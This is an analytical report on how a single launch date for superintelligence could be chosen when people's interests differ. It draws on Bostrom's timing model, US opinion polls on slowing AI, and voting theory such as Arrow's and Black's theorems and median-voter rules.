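# Choosing one launch date for superintelligence when people's interests in the date conflict

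## One launch date for people with different interests

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far outperform humans at almost every intellectual task. Much of the writing about it concerns the possibilities that it could cure diseases that human medicine cannot, perhaps including ageing, and that it could kill everyone. If safety research makes the catastrophe less likely each year, the timing of the launch matters a great deal, and there is a small literature on which launch date would be best. The launch date is when someone deploys superintelligence at full scale. The launch risk is the probability that a launch at that date kills everyone.

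Everyone gets the same launch date, but the best date differs from person to person. Compare a patient with one year to live and a healthy twenty-year-old who can expect sixty more. Suppose that the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, and that anyone who survives the launch can expect another 1,400 years, roughly the life expectancy of someone who kept a twenty-year-old's death rate forever. The patient should want the launch today, because it gives her a 50% chance of those 1,400 years, and she will almost certainly be dead if it happens in ten years. The twenty-year-old does best by waiting about 12.7 years. By then the launch risk has dropped to 13%, and his odds of being alive after the launch have risen from 50% to about 70%, even allowing for the chance that he dies of something else while waiting. These figures are this report's own calculations, using the timing formula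 in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom built his formula to support a comparison between AI development and risky surgery for a fatal condition. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal cardiac event that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of killing her on the day, but if it works she gains many years in better health. Critics often liken AI development to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because a player who puts the revolver down is safe, while people would still face disease and ageing if AI development stopped. Together with other misfortunes, these kill about 170,000 people a day.

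Whether and when a patient should have an operation depends on how much risk she will tolerate, how heavily she discounts later years of life, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available. Each factor has a counterpart in the launch of superintelligence. For example, waiting for the better surgeon corresponds to waiting for safety research.

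The comparison with heart surgery works well for one person. It also shows that the best date will vary, since two heart patients of different ages and temperaments may sensibly choose different days for their operations. Bostrom acknowledges that the prudentially optimal timing of the launch "is not the same for everyone." Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier date than people who are safe and comfortable. So should people who discount the future more steeply, or for whom extra years of life lose value more slowly as they add up.

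### Why nobody can have a private date

Disagreement about timing is harmless among heart patients because each has a separate operation, but a single launch date for superintelligence applies to all eight billion people.

In medicine, consent is enough because the person who gives it is the one who may die, but anyone who consented to the launch would be consenting for everybody. If the patient agrees for both of them, the twenty-year-old faces a coin flip that he would much rather put off, and if he refuses for both, she dies waiting. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a smaller case. A taxi driver asks a passenger, who is sitting with two close relatives, whether to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The three passengers can discuss it, and most people would think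 one refusal enough to stop the jump. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that applying this rule to the whole planet would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority instead. Unlike consent in medicine, that would still override the people who refuse.

A market does no better, because everyone gets the same launch at the same time. Markets cope with differing wants by letting people buy different amounts of a thing, or buy it at different times. A rich patient who paid a laboratory to hurry would be buying an early launch for everyone, including people who would pay to stop it, and the twenty-year-old cannot sell his share of the risk. People could perhaps agree to a worse date in return for compensation, but they would still be bargaining over one date for everyone.

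The benefits are somewhat easier to divide than the risk. Some would reach everyone, as clean air does. Bostrom mentions help in avoiding wars and in countering engineered pathogens. Economists call such things public goods, because one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut anyone out. Medicine is different, since a clinic can turn people away. Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life, and he leaves aside the question of who gains more. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get their 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise by four to five hours (own arithmetic). Anyone who expected to be excluded would face the launch risk with little to gain, and might well prefer no launch at all. The conflict over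 dates is therefore mildest if all survivors get the longer life, as Bostrom assumes, but it exists even then.

With a single launch, everyone also lives or dies together. If eight billion people had separate operations with a 50% death rate, about half would survive, whereas a launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone would leave either everybody or nobody alive. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, and Bostrom notes that the launch risk could be read more generally as the share of the population expected to die. Another commenter in the forum discussion used this equivalence to object to his argument. In Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as the certain death of 97% of people for the benefit of the rest, and the commenter thought most people would find the second morally reprehensible.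 Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even where the totals match. That seems right, but it means that expected years of life leave out something people care about when a whole population shares one gamble.

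Treating the launch as a single event is a simplification. Bostrom says there may be no moment at which anyone "launches" superintelligence, only a long process of advances, deployments and gradual absorption into the economy. He keeps the single event because the trade-offs are easier to see in a simple model, and he expects them to carry over to messier cases. A gradual process might reduce the conflict over benefits a little, for instance if dying patients could try new treatments early. It does much less for the conflict over risks, because if the danger comes from the most capable system running anywhere, people can't protect themselves by declining to use it.

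One of Bostrom's later models replaces the fixed date with a policy of launching when safety test results for the finished system look good enough and waiting otherwise. People with different interests would then disagree about how good the results must be, and the patient would still accept a lower standard than the twenty-year-old would.

### Interests, preferences and future people

A person's prudentially best date is the launch date that maximises that person's own expected good, whatever date he or she claims to prefer. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences can differ from their interests. People may have different beliefs about how dangerous the launch is or how good life after it would be. A grandmother may want a later date than would be best for her because she loves her grandchild. Some people care about generations not yet born, some hope for profit or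 glory from an early launch, and some misjudge their interests or say what they think others want to hear.

Häggström believes that the gap is very wide. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth accepting for the prospect of living to 1,000, would be astonished at the question and name no figure, not even 1%. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the forum discussion that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy life-years captures none of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, though he thought that AI might help them understand the world. A vote on the launch date would collect stated preferences, while a planner with a mortality table would work from prudential interests, so the two methods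 could give the same population different dates.

The best launch date also depends on who belongs to the population. In this debate, a person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, and because there could be an enormous number of them, it gives great weight to avoiding extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to run larger risks. Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view, and a 2003 paper of his argued that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. His 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view, although he wrote in the forum discussion that he would not argue that it is the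 correct one, and the choice has drawn heavy criticism. The conflict between the patient and the twenty-year-old matters much more under this view, because if trillions of future people count equally, what those two stand to gain or lose hardly affects the total.

### From many dates to one

Pareto efficiency is economists' minimal test for a shared decision. A launch date passes if no other date would benefit someone without harming someone else. For the patient and the twenty-year-old, any date more than 12.7 years from now fails, because bringing the launch forward to 12.7 years would help the twenty-year-old and, slightly, the patient. Every date from today up to 12.7 years passes, because an earlier launch would hurt the twenty-year-old and a later one would hurt the patient. The test therefore rules out only dates that are worse for both of them, and does not settle their disagreement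 over the rest.

Choosing one date from that range requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes everyone's preferences or welfare and returns one ranking or one date. Majority voting and adding up expected years of life are both such rules. A vote between the patient and one twenty-year-old is a tie. Adding up years favours the patient, because a launch today gives each of them 700 expected years, 1,400 in all, whereas a launch at his best date gives him 996 and her about one. With a hundred twenty-year-olds and the one patient, however, the same sum picks a date only about ten minutes earlier than the young people's best date (own arithmetic again), even though her situation is the same. Any rule that adds people up is sensitive to numbers in this way, and people disagree about whether that is a merit.

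Bostrom gives no such rule. He says his analysis takes the standpoint of the current world population as a whole, but his formula uses one average person with 40 years left to live. He gets that figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population from global life expectancy and rounding. The resulting date is best for someone with average prospects. In general, it is neither the average of everyone's best dates nor the date that maximises their combined life expectancy.

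When he discusses the differences between people, he considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. He argues that it would probably move the date earlier, partly because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and partly because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. His argument doesn't establish how much extra weight the patient should get, how far the date should move, or how to combine her date with the twenty-year-old's.

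Choosing one launch date raises three separate questions. The first is the theoretical question of whether a best date for the whole population can be defined. It may be that there are only best dates for particular people and a range of efficient compromises between them. If some rule can define such a date, the second question is the moral one of which rule should. The third is who decides, which is a question of authority and power. Having the right to choose is separate from choosing well, since a government with that right might choose badly and a company without it might happen to pick the date that the best rule recommends.

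The surgery analogy blurs the last of these, because in a hospital the person whose interests are at stake also makes the decision. Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis hands the patient's choice to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient in his example keeps the final say, and that an adviser can still set out the trade-offs for her. Likewise, he said, one can study how different launch dates would affect various interests without taking a view on who ought to choose. He adds in his paper that nobody has full control over the timing. He thinks the processes that settle the outcome will probably be neither morally optimal nor especially legitimate, so he is most interested in how the various parties might nudge it.

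## What surveys show about who wants to wait

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans how fast AI should develop, so we can check whether these groups say they want faster development.

In theory, the best launch date varies widely with how long a person can expect to live. Under the earlier assumptions, with a launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best dates for people who can expect 10, 40 and 60 more years of life are about four months, 9.4 years and 12.7 years from now (own arithmetic). The person with 10 years left would want to launch once the risk fell to 48%, while the person with 60 would wait until it fell to 13%.

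The polls measure who wants to wait only indirectly, through questions about the pace of AI, a pause or a ban. They include no questions about respondents' preferred launch date or the highest risk they would accept. All the respondents are American, and the results are not broken down by health.

### Pausing or banning superhuman AI

The survey closest to this question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. About 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% wanted to wait until it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition)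 of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the survey. Almost two thirds also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

A question with a milder condition got a similar answer. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it.

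Even if people who want proof of safety would settle for a launch risk of 1%, they would wait 37 years at the example's rate of progress (own arithmetic), about three times as long as is best for the person with sixty years left. The 30% who chose "never" would wait longer still. Either these respondents are much more pessimistic than the example assumes, or they want something other than the longest expected life.

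### Age

Bryson Gillette's results on age go against the prediction. Of the people who wanted a ban or proof of safety first, 45% were 55 or older. Of the 16% who would let development of superhuman AI go ahead under current conditions, 39% were between 18 and 34. These figures show the ages of people in each camp rather than the views of each age group, but the firm notes that the opponents were older than adults as a whole and the supporters younger, so older people must have been more likely to object.

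Most other polls are about AI in general. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris 100 Poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI needed more or less regulation. In a Fox News poll, voters chose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a government that helps companies develop AI quickly and one that reviews advanced models before release (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government has done enough to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

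The most recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives the figures by age.

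| Source of the figures | Date of poll | Answer | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | May 2025 | Get AI right, even if slower | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Boomers) |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | AI needs much more regulation | 46% (18–29) | 57% (65+) |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 66% (under 30) | 88% (65+) |
| AIPI | June 2026 | Safety review before speed | 55% (18–34) | 78% (65+) |
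| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 74% (18–29) | 70% (65+) |
| Pointer | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60+) |

Older people were more cautious than younger people in four of these six polls, the reverse of what the model predicts. Annenberg's four-point gap is too small to mean much with only a few hundred people in each age group. Only the AP-NORC result fits the prediction. Caution also does not rise or fall steadily with age. Millennials were the least cautious generation in the Axios Harris poll, at 63%, and people aged 30 to 44 were the least likely to want much more regulation in the YouGov poll, at 39%.

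Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled toward AI during the year, and AP-NORC's interviews came last. The wording probably matters too. Someone can favour a safety review without wanting a long delay, or say AI is moving "too fast" because they worry about jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was job losses, including his own. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, against 50% of people 65 or older. Young people may therefore have told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast for reasons unrelated to how long they expect to live. A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship" and that very few people wanted to stop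 AI completely.

Few people want AI to move faster. In a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey of 6,594 people, 2% said that AI was moving too slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which two in ten supported rapid development, but the reason offered there was to stay ahead of countries like China, a motive that is not part of Bostrom's calculation.

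### Income and health

Poorer people don't seem to want an earlier launch either. In YouGov's survey, 25% of people with family incomes below $50,000 expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 44% of people with incomes of $100,000 or more. When Bryson Gillette ranked several approaches to AI development by support, an immediate pause came second among households below $50,000 and did not make the top three in either richer group. The ranking doesn't show how large the difference in support was.

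One explanation is that they expect the gains to go to others. If they are right, their reluctance is prudent.

The nearest thing to evidence about the sick is a study of hospitalised patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998), which Bostrom cites. The researchers asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month. People who made decisions for the patients expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less than they had at first.

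Bostrom uses this study to argue that very old people still want to live. The study supports that, but it weakens another part of his case. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values her present life at about 92% or more of a life in excellent health (own arithmetic), so restoring her health would make each year at most 9% better. Several of Bostrom's tables assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good. That could still be true if superintelligence brings wealth and new experiences as well as health. But old, sick people can have a lot to lose even when their lives look bad from outside, and their reason for haste is mostly that they have little time left.

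### Do people want much longer lives?

The hospital study was about months, but Bryson Gillette's respondents considered something closer to the centuries in the model. Ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI according to 58% of them, and a bad one according to 22%. More of them, 83%, thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which would match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. Some of that gap reflects people's greater unease about superhuman systems. But 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so an end to death was not the strongest attraction. People may also approve of ending death for humanity without wanting another thousand years themselves.

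Bostrom thinks that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. His more cautious calculations use a typical value from health economics to make each extra year worth a little less than the one before. With that value, the coin flip is worth taking only if heads multiplies a person's remaining years by at least about 2.6 (own arithmetic). A launch that turned 40 years into 1,400 far exceeds that. If most people would still refuse the coin flip for that gain, either they value very long lives much less than his calculations imply or they don't believe the offer.

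### Why answers depart from interests

Bostrom's claim is about what would be good for people, so the polls don't refute it. But they show that stated preferences are a poor guide to the interests he describes. His reasons why preferences and interests differ would have different effects on a rule that aggregated people's answers.

Different beliefs about the risk can reverse the order of people's preferred launch dates. Suppose the person with ten years left thinks the launch risk is 95% today, and the person with sixty thinks it is 20%. With the same 10% yearly progress, the older person should now want a launch in 6.4 years and the younger in 4.0 (own arithmetic). A rule that used these dates would treat a belief about the danger as an interest in waiting. Beliefs do vary by age, though survey results conflict on how. In Annenberg's spring survey, 63% of people aged 65 or older expected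 AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of people under 30, which should make older people more eager to launch soon. But Blue Rose Research found that the oldest group was the most pessimistic about AI's future.

Care for relatives brings people's preferred dates closer together. The grandmother asks for a later launch for her grandchild's sake, and a young man who thinks of his parents asks for an earlier one. Bostrom expects the two effects to be roughly equal. Such care might explain a missing age gap, but it can't easily explain a reversed one, since even a grandmother who cared only about her grandchild would ask for the grandchild's best date, not a later one. A rule that adds up stated preferences also counts the grandchild twice, through his own answer and through hers. People whom many others love would get extra weight, whether or not such concern ought to count.

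Concern for future generations generally favors a later date. Two thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but it is unclear whether they were thinking of their own deaths or of the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. If they were thinking of future people, a rule meant to count only existing people would still count future people indirectly, through existing people's answers.

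The hope of private gain gives some people a reason to want an earlier date. In a Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning and 39% of technology workers said they supported unrestricted development. Some of these supporters may hope to profit, and others may think the technology is safer than other people do. They are too few to change the result of most majority votes, but they could have considerable influence under a rule that gives more weight to people who feel strongly.

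Mistakes do the most damage when they are in the same direction, because random ones tend to cancel out in a large population. Neither Verasight's question nor the choice in the Axios Harris poll mentions that some people would die of other causes during a delay. Respondents who overlook this will tend to favor waiting too long. Social pressure may also push answers toward waiting, because it sounds selfish to want everyone to take a risk in order to live longer oneself. This is a guess, and people may feel less of this pressure when filling in an online form than when talking to an interviewer.

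A planner who ignored stated preferences and inferred people's interests from their age and health could also get them wrong. In the hospital study, even the people chosen to decide for the patients misjudged how much the patients valued their remaining time.

### What a better survey would ask

A survey that tried to separate these influences would need each respondent's age, health, income and expected remaining years. It would ask respondents to assume a given launch risk, yearly rate of safety progress and length of life for every survivor, and to choose the launch date that would be best for them alone. The survey has to specify the rate of progress because it affects how far the launch risk should fall before a person stops waiting. If safety progress were 50% a year instead of 10%, the person with forty years left should wait until the launch risk fell to about 3%, rather than 19%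 (own arithmetic).

Researchers could next ask which date the respondent would choose with family in mind, then with everyone alive in mind, and then with future generations included. The changes between answers would measure each kind of concern. They could also ask how dangerous the respondent thinks a launch would be, to find out how much of an ordinary poll answer comes from beliefs about danger. Questions about jobs and investments would show whether the respondent stands to gain personally. To detect mistakes, the researchers could explain the downsides of delay to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. Comparing anonymous answers with answers given face to face would give some idea of social pressure.

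Pollsters should also ask the same people more than once. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents in both spring and summer, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If a rule for choosing the launch date used preferences collected in March, some of them would have changed by July.

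## Voting on the date

Majority voting is the most familiar way to turn many preferred dates into one. It works well with two options but can fail badly with three or more, and a launch could happen on any day of the coming century. We assume for now that people vote for the dates that are prudentially best for them, although the polls suggest that many would not.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual people's rankings of some options into one ranking for society. He chose a handful of modest-looking conditions and proved that no procedure meets all of them when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which for launch dates would be:

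- Unrestricted domain. The procedure works whatever rankings people have, even if someone likes only odd-numbered years.
- Social ordering. The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto. If everyone prefers 2030 to 2040, then 2030 ranks above 2040.
- Nondictatorship. There is nobody whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.
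- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Society's ranking of 2030 against 2040 depends only on how people rank those two dates, and not on what they think of 2050.

Majority voting between pairs of dates meets the last three conditions but can produce a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. If one voter ranks three dates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Whichever date is chosen, a majority prefers another.

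The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Other theorists instead reject one of the theorem's conditions. Gerry Mackie, for example, objects that the independence condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense, such as what voters think of a third candidate who is on the ballot. Arrow also allowed the procedure to use only rankings, so a dying patient's preference for a launch today over one in ten years counts the same as someone else's mild preference. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose, because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

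For launch dates, the unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to give up. Arrow accepted that a procedure need not handle preferences that nobody will have. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about his own slice, nobody will prefer a smaller one. Likewise, a voter is unlikely to want a launch in 2030 or 2050 but hate the idea of 2040.

### Why the middle date wins

Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one best date and likes other dates less the further before it or further after it they fall. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over dates, majority voting never produces a cycle in which date A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The winner is the median voter's best date, which has as many voters' best dates before it as after it.

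In a vote between the median date and any earlier one, the median voter and everyone whose best date is later prefer the median date, and together they make up more than half of the voters. Against any later date, the median voter and everyone whose best date is earlier form a majority for the median date.

Whether this helps depends on whether people's preferences about the launch are single-peaked, and in Bostrom's basic model they are. Let m be a person's mortality hazard now, the yearly rate at which they would die of ordinary causes. The model keeps this rate constant, so it equals one divided by the person's remaining life expectancy, or 1/40 for someone with 40 years left. Let m1 be the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400), and p(t) the launch risk at time t, which starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to r = 0.105. The person's expected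 remaining years if the launch happens at time t are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch and surviving it, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The slope of this curve shows whether a little more waiting helps or hurts:

E′(t) = e^(−mt) × [1 − m/m1 + p(t)(m + r)/m1]

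The factor outside the brackets is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as the expression inside. Within that expression, only p(t) changes over time, and it falls, so the slope can switch from positive to negative once and never back (own derivation). The curve therefore fits Grofman's definition of single-peaked in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, which requires that the slope change sign at most once, from up to down. As the launch risk approaches zero, the expression in brackets approaches 1 − m/m1. This is negative for anyone more likely to die in a given year now than after a successful launch, so all such people would eventually want to stop waiting.

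The proof holds for any values of m, p0 and r, so people who disagree about the danger still have single-peaked preferences. It also holds if people discount later years or count life after the launch as better than life now, because these assumptions change only the constants in the brackets.

Under the earlier assumptions, three equally sized groups with 10, 40 and 60 expected years left would have the following expected years of life for each of four launch dates (own arithmetic).

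| Expected years left now | Launch today | In 0.3 years | In 9.4 years | In 12.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | 701 | 452 | 348 |
| 40 | 700 | 718 | 910 | 896 |
| 60 | 700 | 720 | 983 | 996 |

All three groups gain from waiting until 0.3 years, and all three lose from waiting beyond 12.7 years. Every date from 0.3 to 12.7 years is Pareto-efficient, for the same reason as with the patient and the twenty-year-old. A majority vote selects 9.4 years. The 40-year and 60-year groups prefer it to every earlier date, and the 40-year and 10-year groups prefer it to every later date.

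In this model, the more years a person can expect to live, the later their best launch date. If people differ in nothing else, the winning date is the one that is best for the person with the median remaining life expectancy. Bostrom bases his average person on the world's median age, so his result may be a better guide to how self-interested people would vote than to what is best for the population as a whole.

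A vote on people's stated preferences could have a very different result. If "never" counts as the latest possible date, the median respondent in the Bryson Gillette survey wanted to wait until superhuman AI was safe.

### Getting honest answers

A voting rule that works when people report their true preferences may still fail if they can gain by lying. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that in any voting system where chance plays no part, if voters may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, then either one person dictates the outcome or some voter can sometimes do better by lying. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result, now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, connected it to Arrow's work.

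Averaging is easy to manipulate. Suppose each group reports its best date and the launch happens at the mean. If every group reports honestly, the launch happens in 7.5 years, which is too early for the 60-year group. That group can move the mean to its best date, 12.7 years, by reporting 28.5 (own arithmetic).

The 10-year and 40-year groups would soon respond by asking for a launch today, since both now find the date too late. The 60-year group could then report 38.2 years and still get the 12.7 years it wants. It can exaggerate more than the others because nobody can ask for a date earlier than today, while there is no limit on how late a date people can ask for.

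If the organisers capped answers at 20 years, the 60-year group would report 20, the 10-year group would report today, and the 40-year group could report 8.1 and get exactly the date it wants. The outcome would therefore depend on the cap, which might look like a detail of the ballot paper. Without a cap, a single honest answer of "never" would leave the mean undefined.

The median does not have these problems. If the 60-year group reports 28.5 years, the median is still 9.4. The group could move it only by reporting a date before 9.4, which would bring the launch forward when the group wants it later. This does not contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem covers voters who might have any preferences, and the median ensures that voters cannot gain by lying only when their preferences are single-peaked.

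Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules that share this advantage. If each person reports only a best date, every rule that treats everyone alike, always chooses an efficient date and never rewards a lie works by adding some fixed ballots to the real ones and taking the median of them all. The number of fixed ballots is one less than the number of voters.

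If each of the three groups casts one vote, the rule adds two fixed ballots. If one is for today and the other for the distant future, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 9.4 years. If both are for today, the earliest of the groups' three best dates wins, 0.3 years, and if both are for the distant future, the latest wins, 12.7 years. If both are for year 5, launch is in year 5 unless all three groups want it earlier or all three want it later. A population could therefore build considerable caution or haste into the rule, including the effect of a supermajority requirement, without giving anyone a reason to lie. But someone would have to choose the fixed ballots, and people who wanted different launch dates would want different ones.

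Voting honestly here means giving the date one actually prefers. When the median vote sets the date, a grandmother who wants to wait for her grandchild's sake has no reason to give the date that would be best for herself instead. People could still influence the result by changing other voters' minds about the danger.

### When something better is on the way

The proof of single-peakedness assumes that a person's mortality hazard is constant and that safety improves at a steady rate. The proof still works if safety progress only ever slows down or ordinary life only ever becomes more dangerous, because the expression in brackets still falls. The proof can fail when people expect a future improvement.

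Suppose the 10-year group expects a burst of safety research in year 5 to cut the launch risk to 5%. A launch in 0.3 years still gives its members 701 expected years. A launch just before the burst would give them 602, and one just after it would give them 811 (own arithmetic). Their preferences therefore have two peaks, one at 0.3 years and one just after the burst, and a launch in year 4 is worse for them than either.

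A medical therapy can have the same effect. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. He suggests that it might then make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long and fewer would die during the wait than during a ten-year wait under current conditions. Someone who expects such a therapy may want the launch either immediately, before ageing harms them, or much later, when the risk is tiny. For that person, the worst time to launch is in the years just before the therapy arrives.

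Suppose the population consists of three equal blocs:

- Bloc A has 10 expected years left and believes that the launch risk is 50% and falls 10% a year.
- Bloc B has 60 expected years left and agrees about the rate of progress, but believes that the risk today is 95%.
- Bloc C believes that the risk is 50% and falls just under 3% a year (r = 0.03). Its members have a 5% yearly mortality hazard and expect a therapy to reduce it to 0.1% from year 10.

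The population votes on whether to launch now, in year 10 or in year 130. Each bloc's expected years of life, calculated for this report using that bloc's own beliefs, are as follows:

| Bloc | Launch now | Year 10 | Year 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 432 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 802 | 214 |
| C | 700 | 542 | 822 |

Blocs A and C prefer launching now to year 10, A and B prefer year 10 to year 130, and B and C prefer year 130 to launching now, so each date loses to another in a majority vote. This Condorcet cycle arises because bloc C's preferences have two peaks, one today and another in about year 133, with their low point in year 10. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second would not help, since all three dates would get three points.

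Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three dates by having it enter last. If people vote first between launching now and launching in year 10, and then between the winner and year 130, year 130 wins. If the first vote is between year 10 and year 130, launching now wins, and if it is between now and year 130, year 10 wins.

The same example shows how a bloc can gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the first vote is between launching now and launching in year 10. If bloc A votes honestly for launching now, that option wins the round but then loses to year 130, and bloc A expects only 10 years of life. If it votes for year 10 instead, year 10 wins the round and then beats year 130, and bloc A expects 432 years of life.

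But two peaks are not enough to cause a circle. Suppose everyone agrees on the launch risk at every date, and people differ only in their death rates. Take two people who are alive at the earlier of two dates and are deciding whether to wait for the later one. The one with the higher death rate can expect less life between the two dates and is less likely to reach the later launch, but their situations are otherwise the same. So if the sicker person prefers to wait, the healthier one does too. The median person's favourite date therefore wins a majority vote, however many peaks individual curves have (own argument). Economists call such preferences single-crossing, and Saporiti (2006) showed in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* that they also allow voting rules that nobody can manipulate.

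The argument still holds if a therapy lowers everyone's death rate, provided that people who were healthier before it never become more likely to die than those who were sicker. It can fail if the therapy helps only some people, or if people disagree about the risk, as the three blocs do. Majority preferences can therefore form a circle only if an expected improvement gives someone's preferences two peaks and there is also some further disagreement or inequality. These conditions make a circle less of a threat than Arrow's theorem alone might suggest, although people do disagree widely about the risk.

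According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and John Dryzek argue that deliberation can give people's preferences enough common structure for majority voting to work, and a later study by List and colleagues found evidence that it sometimes does. If deliberation led the three blocs to agree about the launch risk and to expect the same therapy for everyone, the circle would disappear.

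### Voting on two dates at once

Bostrom divides the time before launch into the wait until superintelligence is technically possible to deploy and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. Launching in year 8 after a four-year pause could therefore be safer than launching in year 8 with no pause. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability sooner than would otherwise happen and use some of the time saved for the pause.

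If the population votes on both periods together, the options no longer lie on one line, and there may be no median plan. Moulin noted that the idea of single-peaked preferences does not carry over directly to two dimensions. According to Aldrich's *Duncan Black*, Black hoped to extend his theorem into a general theory of politics but never completed the extension.

The economist Charles Plott explained much of the difficulty in 1967. Each voter's ideal plan can be marked as a point on a map, with the capability date on one axis and the length of the pause on the other. Suppose an odd number of people vote, their preferences vary smoothly, and exactly one of them has the proposed plan as an ideal. The plan can then withstand every small amendment only if the remaining voters form pairs that want to move it in exactly opposite directions. If even one pair's directions are not exactly opposite,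 some majority can agree on a change. This balance is easy to achieve when only the date is in question, because voters can only want it earlier or later, but it would be a remarkable coincidence when the length of the pause is also in question.

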